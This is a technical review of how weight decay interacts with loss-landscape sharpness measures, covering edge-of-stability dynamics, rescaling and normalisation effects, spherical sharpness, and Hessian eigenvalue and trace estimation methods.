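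Each eigenvalue includes 2λ/k from the penalty. Without that term, the trace for the training loss is 2k·w^(2k−2), which falls as λ rises because w shrinks. For three weights and m = 1, the trace is 6 when λ is close to zero and 5.2 at λ = 0.3. At λ ≈ 1.19, the best product jumps from ½ to 0, and the trace drops from 2.4 to 0. Kamber and Parhi give this critical λ for any depth and target. As λ approaches zero, the largest eigenvalue tends to 2k|m|^(2−2/k). With m = 1, this is 4 for two layers, 6 for three and 8 for four, although all three networks compute the same function.

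They then replace the weights with matrices, which gives a deep linear network. For almost every target matrix, all global minima again have the same product, and every layer has the same Frobenius norm. With two layers W₁ and W₂ and a d × d target, their expressions give an unpenalised trace of 2d(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), so the penalty is again proportional to this trace. For deeper networks they have only a lower bound on the trace. With N weights, that bound includes the term (2λ/k)N, which comes entirely from the penalty.

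These results assume squared error, a fully observed target matrix and hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They also describe only global minima. With three or more layers, the penalised loss has other local minima where training can stop.

### Flattest is not always smallest

Weight decay and a direct search for flat minima can favour different solutions. In *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023) ask which solution a deep linear network would reach if it minimised the Hessian trace among all exact fits. They take the data to be n linear measurements of an unknown matrix and assume the restricted isometry property, which means that, for any low-rank matrix, the average squared measurement is within a factor of 1 ± δ of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

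Under this assumption, the flattest exact fit has nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, and keeping it small favours low-rank matrices. If the true matrix has rank r and size d × d, on the order of r × 2d random measurements are enough to recover it approximately, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm instead requires on the order of d² measurements. For a rank-one 100 × 100 matrix, the first method needs hundreds of measurements and the second needs ten thousand, ignoring constants. Gatmiry and colleagues note that sharper solutions may also generalise well, since the result covers only the flattest ones.

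In a network with k layers, weight decay in effect penalises the sum of the singular values of the product of the weight matrices, each raised to the power 2/k. With two layers, this sum is the nuclear norm, so weight decay favours the same matrices as minimising the Hessian trace.

With three layers, an unregularised network could compute the same function as one trained with weight decay, but at a flatter point. Suppose the target is a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one with singular value 1. Decay makes the three layers equal in size, which gives a Hessian trace of 42 in Kamber and Parhi's scaling. Enlarging the two outer layers by a factor of about 1.47 and shrinking the middle one to keep the product unchanged lowers the trace to about 28.

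Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, give an even simpler case. They train a network with one weight per input, Σ xᵢwᵢ², on a single example with the loss ½(Σ xᵢwᵢ² − y)². At any exact fit, the sharpness is 4 Σ xᵢ²wᵢ². When all inputs are positive, the exact fit with the smallest weights uses only the largest input, while the flattest fit uses only the smallest input.

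With inputs (2, 1) and target 2, the smallest solution is w = (1, 0), which has squared length 1 and sharpness 16. The flattest is w = (0, √2), with squared length 2 and sharpness 8. Any positive λ turns the flatter solution into a saddle, so a small change in w₁ is enough to move training towards the sharper one. Weight decay can therefore double the sharpness in this network, even under squared error. Switching from cross-entropy to squared error changes the likely direction of the effect but does not guarantee it.

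### The step size as a ceiling

Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle at a minimum only if the curvature in every direction is below 2/η. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.02, the limit is h = 100. At h = 99 the factor is −0.98, so the weights overshoot the minimum at each step but slowly settle. At h = 101 the factor is −1.02, and the swings grow sevenfold in 100 steps.

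Training tends to drive networks up to this boundary. Cohen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue almost always keeps rising while it is below the boundary, which they called progressive sharpening. When they simulated infinitely small steps for a VGG-19 image classifier on CIFAR-10, the eigenvalue rose from about 6 to 2,228. With steps of ordinary size, it stops rising at or just above 2/η, the edge of stability. The loss then goes up and down between steps but keeps falling over longer stretches.

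In one run they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had levelled off at 200. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Under squared error the sharpness typically stays at the limit, without the late drop seen under cross-entropy.

Cohen and colleagues don't know why progressive sharpening happens. They found less of it in wide or shallow networks and on small data sets. Momentum in its standard form, with coefficient β, changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. Their precise rule applies only to full-batch training. With SGD the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions.

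Matveev and colleagues compared the end points of full-batch runs that differed only in step size η, training each network from the same initial weights to the same training loss. Below a critical step size of about 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach, the final sharpness and the size of the weights hardly changed. Above it, the final sharpness followed 2/η, and larger steps produced larger weights. They saw this with squared error and cross-entropy, and in fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. So when larger steps cause the flattening, flatter solutions tend to have larger weights, the opposite of what happens in the two-weight example.

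### Weight decay at the edge of stability

The penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, so the sharpness of the training loss itself should stop rising at 2/η − λ. Saether, Kolic and colleagues tested this in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* by training on the first 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and full-batch gradient descent.

One of their networks was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two fully connected hidden layers and about 657,000 weights. The other was a convolutional network (CNN) with about 31,000 weights. Both used ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The step size was 0.02 for the MLP and 0.01 for the CNN. The CNN had a smaller step size because its sharpness starts at about 90, too close to the limit of 100 that a step size of 0.02 would set.

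Weight decay slowed progressive sharpening in both networks. In the MLP, weak decay left the final sharpness near 100, but above a critical strength, stronger decay led to lower final sharpness. At λ = 0.02 the sharpness stopped near 80 instead of the expected 99.98, and the results were consistent across six random seeds. The CNN still reached 2/η = 200 at every λ tested, but the oscillations around that level died down faster with stronger decay.

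To explain these results, they model two quantities near the limit. The first, x, is the distance from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, and the second, y, is the sharpness minus 2/η. Leaving out a small offset in x, each step changes them to

x ← −x(1 + ηy + ηλ)

y ← (1 − ηλ)y + η(α − βx²/2 − λc)

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β is the squared length of ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness with respect to the weights. The dot product c = ∇S·w is the global alignment between that gradient and the weight vector.

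Without decay, α pushes the sharpness up until y is positive. From then on, x flips sign at every step and grows in size until βx²/2 exceeds α and pushes the sharpness back down. The oscillations in x then shrink, and the cycle starts again. The factor 1 − ηλ acts as friction on this cycle, which fades like e^(−λt/2), where t is steps times step size. For the CNN with λ = 0.02, the half-life is about 6,900 steps, which is slow for runs of 4,000 to 25,000 steps, so friction may not account for all the observed damping. It also cannot explain the level of 80, because with friction alone the sharpness still settles at 2/η − λ.

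The global alignment term can explain why the sharpness settles below the limit. Weight decay shrinks the whole weight vector, and c measures how fast the sharpness increases with the overall size of the weights. If c is positive, each step of decay lowers the sharpness by about ηλc. Once c exceeds α/λ + λ, this reduction outweighs progressive sharpening. If that happens before the sharpness reaches the limit, the sharpness settles at a lower level, where the two effects balance. Saether, Kolic and colleagues measured c and α during training. In the MLP with strong decay, c crossed the threshold before the sharpness reached the limit, but in the CNN it stayed below the threshold throughout the rise in sharpness.

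They do not explain the difference between the architectures, but a rough calculation suggests that it probably lies in α. Both networks have three layers of weights. Ignoring biases, doubling all the weights multiplies J by 4 and JᵀJ by 16, so c should be about four times the sharpness in both the MLP and the CNN whenever the residual term is small. For the MLP to rest at a sharpness of 80 with λ = 0.02, α would have to be about 4 × 80 × 0.02 = 6.4.

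In the model, the oscillations disappear once the sharpness settles below the limit, but the loss of the actual MLP kept rising and falling between steps at a sharpness of 80. They therefore argue that training was still at the edge of stability. Yet with η = 0.02, a curvature of 80 multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.6 at each step, so the oscillations should die out quickly. Cohen and colleagues had seen ReLU networks become unstable slightly below 2/η, possibly because the loss of these networks is not smooth, but 80 is a fifth below 2/η, which is a large gap.

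The model also assumes that only one eigenvalue is at the limit. In the CNN, other eigenvalues eventually reached it too, and the sharpness then became erratic. Above λ = 0.025, the MLP sharpened so slowly that its sharpness did not settle within a reasonable training time. All the evidence comes from small networks trained on full batches, and no one has yet extended the underlying theory to mini-batches.

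### Checks on the step size

If two runs with η = 0.02 both finish with a largest eigenvalue of 100, the step size may be hiding an effect of decay. With smaller steps, one might have ended at 300 and the other at 2,000. In full-batch training without momentum, if η times the largest eigenvalue is near 2, the step size set the sharpness. With standard momentum of 0.9, the corresponding value is 3.8.

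If only the run without decay is at the limit, its sharpness is probably lower than it would be with smaller steps. Decay may therefore have flattened the MLP more than the drop from about 100 to 80 suggests.

The cleanest remedy is to repeat both runs with smaller step sizes until their final sharpness no longer depends on η. This can take many more steps. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a VGG network with batch normalisation would need at least 16,622 steps to stay below the 2/η limit throughout training, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. If that takes too much compute, the trace of the Hessian is worth reporting alongside the largest eigenvalue, because the limit does not fix the sum of all the eigenvalues. The step size can still affect the trace, though, because the next few eigenvalues also tend to rise to 2/η and stop there.

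Weight decay delays the point at which sharpness reaches the limit, so a comparison early in training can show a flatter network with decay even if both runs later reach the same sharpness. Many training schedules also cut the step size near the end, which raises the limit and lets sharpness climb again. If training stops soon after the cut, the measured gap may reflect only how fast sharpness was rising in each run. Recording sharpness at several points after the last cut shows whether it has levelled off. If it is still rising in either run, the gap depends on when training stopped and can't yet be attributed to the solutions themselves.

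## Account for rescaling and normalisation layers

In many architectures, rescaling some of the weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged but can greatly change the Hessian of the loss. Weight decay changes the scale of these weights, so a network trained with it may reach a sharper minimum because it learned a different function, or only because its weights are smaller.

### Rescaling ReLU layers

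Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use this property in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to change a network's sharpness without changing its predictions. They multiply all the weights in one layer by α and divide those in the next layer by α, so the two factors cancel.

The two-weight network shows the effect if we put a ReLU between the weights, so that the output is w₂·max(0, w₁x). With x = 1, a target of 1 and squared error, w = (1, 1) fits exactly. So does (10, 0.1), and the two networks agree on every other input as well. Their Hessians are

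H(1, 1) = [1 1; 1 1]

H(10, 0.1) = [0.01 1; 1 100]

Rescaling divides each Hessian entry by the scaling factors of its two weights. The top left entry is divided by 100 and the bottom right entry is multiplied by 100. The largest eigenvalue rises from 2 to 100.01. Because the trace is α² + 1/α², increasing α can make this eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

Dinh and colleagues prove that the same holds at any minimum of a ReLU network where the Hessian is not zero. Rescaling can make both the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large, and in deeper networks it can do this to many eigenvalues at once. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows that sharpness can also be arbitrarily high in networks without ReLUs if one layer's weights are small enough. So when one minimum generalises better than another, the better one can be rescaled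 to be the sharper of the two. The volume of the low-loss region does not separate them either, because Dinh and colleagues show that it is infinite around every minimum of a ReLU network.

The box measure of Keskar and colleagues still changes under rescaling, but less than the largest eigenvalue does. The box narrows as a weight shrinks, but never below a fixed minimum width. Between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the measure rises about ninefold, compared with fiftyfold for the eigenvalue.

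Weight decay removes much of this freedom by gradually balancing the two layers, as in the squared-error example, whereas training with small steps and no decay keeps any initial imbalance. In two-layer ReLU networks, rescaling therefore tends to make the run without decay look sharper.

### Gradients change too

Granziol replies that the same argument would also count against using gradients. The two-weight network outputs 2 at both w = (2, 1) and the equivalent point (20, 0.1). Its gradient is (1, 2) at the first point and (0.1, 20) at the second, which is about nine times as long. Gradient descent finds good solutions anyway, and nobody changes the parameterisation during training. Granziol concludes that rescaling is not a strong reason to reject Hessian measures in practice, and that whether they predict generalisation remains an open question.

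Granziol slightly overstates the symmetry by writing that rescaling can give the gradient any size and direction. In this example, rescaling preserves the sign of each gradient component and the product of the components, which is 2 at both points. Hessian measures could still be useful for comparing networks whose weights are similar in size.

The comparison with gradients is weaker than it looks, because researchers use the size of the sharpness to rank separately trained networks, and they don't use the size of the gradient that way. Gradient descent uses the gradient at one point to choose a step from that point.

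The argument from a fixed parameterisation also fails in the case Granziol studies, because weight decay directly changes the length of the weight vector even when the architecture is fixed. Two runs with different λ can therefore differ by the kind of rescaling that Dinh and colleagues describe.

### Weights before a normalisation layer

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from a unit's input and divides by the batch standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by c > 0 multiplies the input and both statistics by c, so the normalised value stays the same. Layer normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation across a layer's units, so multiplying all the layer's weights by c leaves the normalised values unchanged.

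For scale-invariant weights like these, L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to w brings out one factor of c each time:

c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)

c²∇²L(cw) = ∇²L(w)

Multiplying w by c thus divides the gradient by c and the Hessian by c². Halving the norm of w quadruples every Hessian eigenvalue and the trace, without changing any predictions. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) notes this scaling of the Hessian while discussing second-order optimisers, and *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) states it for any scale-invariant function.

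Li and colleagues also use the toy loss L = x²/(x² + y²), which makes the law easy to check. Every point with x = 0 and y ≠ 0 is a minimum with zero loss, and the curvature there is 2/y², which is 2 at y = 1 and 8 at y = ½. Rescaling can also make these minima as flat as we like, whereas in the two-weight ReLU network the trace never falls below 2.

Measuring sharpness at a fixed weight norm removes the effect of rescaling. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) defines spherical sharpness as the largest Hessian eigenvalue after rescaling the weights to length one. By the 1/c² law, this equals ‖w‖² times the raw largest eigenvalue, so once the raw value is known, no further Hessian computation is needed.

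Granziol's comparisons use the raw Hessian, even for networks with batch normalisation. In a large WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Hessian's spectral norm was almost 30 times higher with weight decay than without it. If all the weights were scale-invariant, shortening the weight vector by a factor of about 5.5 would alone produce that ratio. Whether decay shortens the weights that much depends on the step size and the length of training.

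### The norm that decay maintains

Van Laarhoven points out that, under normalisation, an L2 penalty does not favour simpler functions. Shrinking the weights lowers the penalty without changing the function, so the penalised loss has no minimum. Rescaling w does not change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to w, and the usual condition for a minimum, ∇L(w) = −λw, cannot hold for non-zero weights.

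This right angle also prevents the weights from shrinking to zero. A step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer, while decay makes it shorter. By Pythagoras, one SGD step gives

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

Let g be the batch gradient at unit norm, so that ‖∇L(w)‖ = ‖g‖/‖w‖. The length stops changing when growth and shrinkage cancel. Ignoring the tiny (ηλ)² term, this happens when 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²‖g‖²/‖w‖², or

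‖w‖⁴ = η‖g‖²/(2λ)

where ‖g‖² is an average over batches. Quadrupling λ halves ‖w‖² and so doubles the raw Hessian, if g and the spherical sharpness stay fixed. For example, suppose η = 0.1, ‖g‖² = 1 and the spherical sharpness is 50. With λ = 0.0005, the squared norm settles at 10 and the raw sharpness at 5. With λ = 0.002, they settle at 5 and 10.

Van Laarhoven derived this balance from a simple random model of the gradients. Li and colleagues derived it from a continuous-time model of SGD, with the variance of the gradient noise in place of ‖g‖². They assume that this variance stays nearly constant at unit norm, which was roughly true in their experiments. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same equilibrium and finds that each step then moves the weights by a fraction √(2ηλ) of their length. In the example this is 1% for λ = 0.0005 and 2% for λ =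 0.002. Decay therefore affects which function the network learns by changing the relative size of its steps, even though the penalty does not favour simpler functions.

Other optimisers give different ratios. Van Laarhoven finds that under Adam with an L2 penalty the norm scales as the cube root of η/λ, so quadrupling λ raises the raw Hessian about 2.5-fold. AdamW's steps have roughly the same length whatever the weight norm, so by the Pythagoras argument the same change in λ should raise the raw Hessian fourfold.

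Without decay, the weight norm keeps growing. With the same η and g, and starting from a squared norm of 10, the squared norm reaches about 46 after 100,000 steps. Raw sharpness falls from 5 to 1.1 over those steps, even if spherical sharpness never changes. The measured effect of decay therefore depends on how long the undecayed run continues, as it does with cross-entropy on separable data, but here the cause is the weight norm rather than the confidence of the predictions.

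Reaching equilibrium takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 20,000 steps, or about 51 passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises it to 200,000 steps, which is longer than many training runs. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), reviewing this literature, notes that sudden changes in the learning rate can also move the norm away from equilibrium. The equilibrium formula may therefore describe the middle of training better than the final weights, on which researchers usually measure sharpness.

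Van Laarhoven tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. Where training had time to converge, the weight norm followed the predicted scaling. When the weights were reset to length one after every update, λ had almost no effect on test error, except when λ was large. So weight decay worked mainly by controlling the norm in that network.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how little we may learn about a network's function from its raw Hessian. They trained two PreResNet32 image classifiers with the same initial learning rate η and weight decay λ, then halved η in one and λ in the other at the same seven points in training. For most of the run, the two had nearly the same training and test accuracy and the same ratio η/‖w‖². After the last halving, η was 128 times larger in the run where only λ was halved, so ‖w‖² must have been about 128 times larger too.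 If the two networks had equal spherical sharpness, their raw Hessians differed by a factor of about 128.

### Spherical sharpness falls

Lyu and colleagues argue that weight decay reduces spherical sharpness in normalised networks, even while raw sharpness rises or stays level.

Near a minimum the gradient is small, so decay shrinks the weights faster than the steps lengthen them, and the raw Hessian grows. In full-batch training this continues until the Hessian's largest eigenvalue reaches the edge of stability at 2/η. The weights then oscillate across the valley along its sharpest direction. Curvature varies along the valley floor, and each oscillation moves the weights slightly towards lower spherical sharpness. Raw sharpness stays near 2/η because the weight norm shrinks as spherical sharpness falls.

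Their theorem proves this under fairly restrictive conditions:

- training uses full-batch gradient descent with a sufficiently small product ηλ
- the loss is smooth and invariant to rescaling the whole weight vector
- the minima form a smooth surface on the unit sphere, with curvature in every direction that leads off it
- the largest Hessian eigenvalue is unique at each of these minima
- training starts close to such a minimum, with a small random displacement, and already near the edge of stability.

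With high probability, the direction of the weights then approximately follows a path of decreasing spherical sharpness, at a speed proportional to ηλ. By the paper's formula, spherical sharpness can fall by at most a factor of e², about 7.4, every 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is every 20,000 steps, so a run of a few thousand steps would hardly show the effect.

For linear regression with batch normalisation, they prove that the path leads to the exact fit with the shortest weight vector in the equivalent ordinary linear model. Decay reaches this fit by lowering spherical sharpness. In Krogh and Hertz's unnormalised network, decay also selects the shortest fit, but without changing the Hessian.

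Their main experiment trained a VGG-11 image classifier on CIFAR-10, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. They modified the network to make all its trainable weights scale-invariant. It fitted every training image after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and accuracy rose to 84.3%. Without decay, spherical sharpness changed little after the first few steps and accuracy stayed at 66.4%. With decay but no normalisation, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.3% after the network had fitted the data.

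These results support a link between decay, spherical sharpness and accuracy, but about 12 of the 15 points gained came after the instability. The theorem covers small oscillations around the minima, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that disruptions this large may not always reduce sharpness. Their final normalisation layer also had a fixed scale, which limited the network's confidence much as label smoothing does. Under cross-entropy, networks trained without decay become flatter as their confidence grows, and the fixed scale removes most of this effect. In an ordinary classifier, where confidence can grow, spherical sharpness could still be lower without decay.

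They also varied η and λ while keeping ηλ constant, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. All four runs ended with nearly the same spherical sharpness. The last column gives 2/η, the raw sharpness expected at the edge of stability.

| η | λ | Best test accuracy | Expected raw sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000005 | 54.6% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 54.3% | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 53.7% | 2,000 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 52.7% | 200,000 |

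Looking only at λ and the raw Hessian would suggest that decay had sharpened the minimum a millionfold. With η fixed at 0.1 and only λ varied, the best accuracy within 400,000 steps rose from 48.9% without decay to 55.1% at λ = 0.0005, and spherical sharpness fell faster with stronger decay.

The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-20 with ReLU units and in a matrix completion task, where the goal was to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank two from 800 of its entries. In the matrix task, the error over all entries dropped from 1.12 to 0.013 as spherical sharpness fell. All of these experiments used full-batch training. Lyu and colleagues leave mini-batch SGD to future work and suggest that it may reduce a quantity other than spherical sharpness.

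### Measures that miss the benefit of decay

Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, compared several sharpness measures in networks trained with mini-batches. They started from an earlier finding that networks with weight decay only in the first 50 epochs do about as well as those with decay throughout, while starting decay after epoch 50 brings little benefit. They repeated these schedules with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and added DenseNet-121 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Early decay kept the weight norm low for the rest of training.

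They then checked whether sharpness could explain which schedules generalised better. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, the box measure of Keskar and colleagues, and the loss after adding random noise of a fixed size all gave wrong or inconsistent answers. The box measure, for instance, suggested that networks trained without decay were in flat minima and should generalise well. Only one measure consistently matched the accuracies, the expected loss when each weight changes by a random percentage:

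S(γ) = E[L(w ⊙ (1 + γδ))]

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, δ has independent standard normal entries, and γ is around 0.1. Each weight's perturbation is proportional to its size, so rescaling cancels out. In the two-weight ReLU network, S(0.1) is about 0.010 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). If every weight instead gets noise of standard deviation 0.1, the result is about 0.010 at the first point and 0.50 at the second.

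This is encouraging but limited evidence for the multiplicative measure. It comes from three architectures and four schedules, and picking the one measure of four that fits makes a chance match more likely. S(γ) also includes the training loss, so comparing runs with different training losses requires subtracting the unperturbed loss first.

Bjorck and colleagues also trained networks without decay but rescaled the weights after every epoch to match the norm of a decayed run. This roughly reproduced the test accuracy of each schedule. The finding agrees with van Laarhoven's result that decay helps these networks largely by keeping the weight norm small, which makes each update larger relative to the weights. The smaller norm also raises the raw Hessian, so raw sharpness and accuracy can rise together without either causing the other.

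### Report the norm beside the Hessian

A comparison of runs with and without weight decay should report the weight norm and at least one sharpness measure that rescaling doesn't change, alongside the raw Hessian. For scale-invariant weights, the raw Hessian's largest eigenvalue times ‖w‖² is enough to start with. Both the Hessian and the norm should be computed over only those weights. The output layer usually isn't scale-invariant, and neither are biases or the scale and shift parameters in normalisation layers.

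Before relying on scale invariance, it helps to test it by doubling the weights assumed to have it. This should leave the training loss unchanged and divide their part of the Hessian by four. If the loss changes, the code has included the wrong weights, or batch normalisation is in evaluation mode, where it uses stored averages that do not adjust when the weights change. The mode can also greatly change the measured effect of weight decay. Granziol's WideResNet was almost 30 times sharper with decay in training mode, but nearly 1,000 times sharper in evaluation mode.

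Spherical sharpness corrects for rescaling all the weights by a common factor, but not for rescaling each normalised layer separately, which also leaves the predictions unchanged. Shrinking the weights of just one such layer raises the spherical sharpness if they become small enough. *BN-invariant sharpness regularizes the training model to better generalization* (2021) proposes a measure for networks with batch normalisation that handles separate rescaling. The multiplicative noise of Bjorck and colleagues also handles it, as does adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation to the weight's size.

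If weight decay doubles the raw Hessian, halves ‖w‖² and leaves the rescaling-invariant measures unchanged, it has shrunk the weights, and there is no sign that it found a sharper function. If the invariant measures fall while the raw Hessian rises, the network is sharper by the raw Hessian but flatter by the invariant measures, so the report has to specify the measure. If the invariant measures also rise, rescaling alone can't explain the result, and the next thing to check is the confidence of the predictions.

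## Measure the sharpness of a trained network

Granziol's WideResNet has 36,546,980 weights, so its Hessian has about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ entries and would take up more than 5,000 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Nobody computes a matrix that large, but we can estimate its largest eigenvalue and trace from its products with a modest number of vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient.

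### Hessian-vector products

Computing Hv takes two rounds of backpropagation. The first gives the gradient g = ∇L(w). The dot product of g and v is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to w gives Hv, because v does not depend on w. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) states that the second round takes as much computation as one gradient, and provides open-source code for the methods below.

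In the two-weight network with L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², choosing v = (1, 0) gives g·v = w₁w₂² − w₂. At w = (2, 1), its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 1 and 3, which form the first column of H = [1 3; 3 4].

Two quick checks catch most coding errors. For random vectors u and v, u·Hv and v·Hu should agree up to rounding. For a small ε, Hv should also be close to [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)]/(2ε). If the first check fails, dropout or random data augmentation is probably still on, so each product comes from a slightly different loss.

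Transformers need one more change, because fast attention code such as FlashAttention usually lacks the second derivatives (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*). *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses a plain, slower attention routine for its measurements instead.

### The largest eigenvalue

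Power iteration is the simplest method:

1. Start with a random vector v of length one.
2. Compute u = Hv and record the estimate v·u.
3. Replace v with u/‖u‖ and repeat step 2 until the estimate settles.

Each multiplication stretches v most along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue. On the matrix above, starting from (1, 0), the first three estimates are 1, 5.5 and 5.846, and the true value is 5.854. The method stores only a couple of vectors, but it converges slowly when the top eigenvalues are close together. The estimate cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, so stopping early makes a network look flatter than it is. If the most negative eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, power iteration converges to it and gives a negative estimate.

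The Lanczos algorithm gets more out of the same products by keeping the earlier vectors:

1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length one.
2. For j = 1 to m, compute u = Hqⱼ and record aⱼ = qⱼ·u. Subtract from u its components along q₁ to qⱼ, record the remaining length bⱼ, and divide by it to get qⱼ₊₁.
3. Build an m × m matrix with the a values on the diagonal and the b values next to it, and compute its eigenvalues.

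On the 2×2 matrix, starting from (1, 0), this gives a = (1, 4) and b₁ = 3. The small matrix is then H itself, so two products give both eigenvalues exactly. In a large network, the largest eigenvalue of the small matrix approaches that of H from below, and the smallest from above, so stopping early again underestimates the largest one.

According to Granziol, the computation is proportional to NPm and the memory to Pm, for N examples, P weights and m Lanczos steps. With the 100 steps typical of that paper, the WideResNet needs about 15 gigabytes to store the vectors. Skipping the subtraction of earlier vectors saves memory, but rounding errors then produce false copies of the top eigenvalues. Lanczos estimates the middle of the spectrum less reliably than the ends. When Granziol used it to count eigenvalues near zero, the cluster at zero sometimes split in two.

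Kalra and colleagues warn that these solvers can take hundreds of iterations and still fail to converge. For language models of up to 7 billion weights, they instead use "critical sharpness", defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size along the optimiser's next update direction at which the loss rises. Measuring it takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic and the update is plain gradient descent, critical sharpness approximates an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. At a converged solution with an L2 penalty, the loss gradient is −λw, so searching along it would measure curvature along the weight vector and could miss the sharpest direction.

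The test for the edge of stability is also different for Adam. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the numbers by which Adam divides each weight's step. Kalra and colleagues show that the step size limits the largest eigenvalue of D^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2), and that with decoupled decay the limit is (2/η − λ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is Adam's momentum coefficient. At β₁ = 0.9 this is about 38/η. Comparing the largest eigenvalue of H with 2/η therefore doesn't show whether a network trained with AdamW is at the edge of stability.

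### The trace

Hutchinson's estimator finds the trace from random vectors, or probes:

1. Fill a vector v with random entries of +1 or −1.
2. Compute Hv and record v·Hv.
3. Repeat k times and average.

The product v·Hv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j. The diagonal terms equal Hᵢᵢ because vᵢ² is always 1. The off-diagonal terms average to zero because vᵢvⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average of v·Hv is the trace of H.

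For H = [1 3; 3 4], the probe v = (1, 1) gives vᵀHv = 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, and v = (1, −1) gives 1 + 4 − 6 = −1. The other two possible probes repeat these values. The average is 5, the correct trace, but each one-probe estimate is off by 6. With k independent probes the standard error is 6/√k, so 100 probes give a standard error of 0.6, or 12% of the trace. Normally distributed entries also work, but here they would raise the standard error to 8.4/√k.

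Each probe already computes Hv, so finding its squared length takes almost no extra computation. The average of these squared lengths is the squared Frobenius norm of H. In the example, the squared length is 65 for (1, 1) and 5 for (1, −1), and their average is 35, the correct value.

The relative error depends on the matrix. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, tested the estimator on a small convolutional layer with a known trace of 6.10. With 500 probes it was off by 0.039 on average, or 0.6%. Large positive and negative eigenvalues that nearly cancel would make the relative error much larger. Every trace estimate therefore needs a standard error, computed from the spread of the individual probes.

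### Choices that change the answer

The penalty is the easiest choice to get wrong, because whether the measured loss includes it depends on where the code applies weight decay. The loss contains no penalty if the optimiser shrinks the weights, but if the training script adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, each eigenvalue rises by λ. At an illustrative λ of 0.0005, this adds about 18,000 to the WideResNet's trace. This can be corrected by removing the penalty before measuring, or by subtracting λ times the number of penalised weights from the trace afterwards.

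The same arithmetic can rule out the penalty as the main cause of a published increase in sharpness. In Granziol's linear classifier of MNIST digits, the mean eigenvalue was 0.0132 without decay and 0.0171 with λ = 0.0005. Even if the second figure included the penalty, the penalty would account for only 0.0005 of the 0.0039 increase.

Implementations can also differ in which parameters they include. Liu, Yu and Lin (2023), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace*, leave out the biases. Others might leave out the scale and shift parameters of normalisation layers. Either choice is reasonable if it is the same for every run.

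With batch normalisation, training and evaluation mode define different loss functions. In training mode, each prediction depends on the other images in the batch, so the Hessian depends on the batch size used for measuring. The training-mode loss also has no curvature along the direction of the scale-invariant weights, but the stored averages used in evaluation mode reintroduce it. Granziol prefers evaluation mode because the model makes predictions in that mode. Training mode is better suited to questions about the edge of stability or spherical sharpness, because SGD follows the training-mode loss. It makes sense to report both, since the choice changed Granziol's sharpness ratio so much. Forward passes in training mode normally update the stored averages, so the code should save them beforehand and restore them after measuring.

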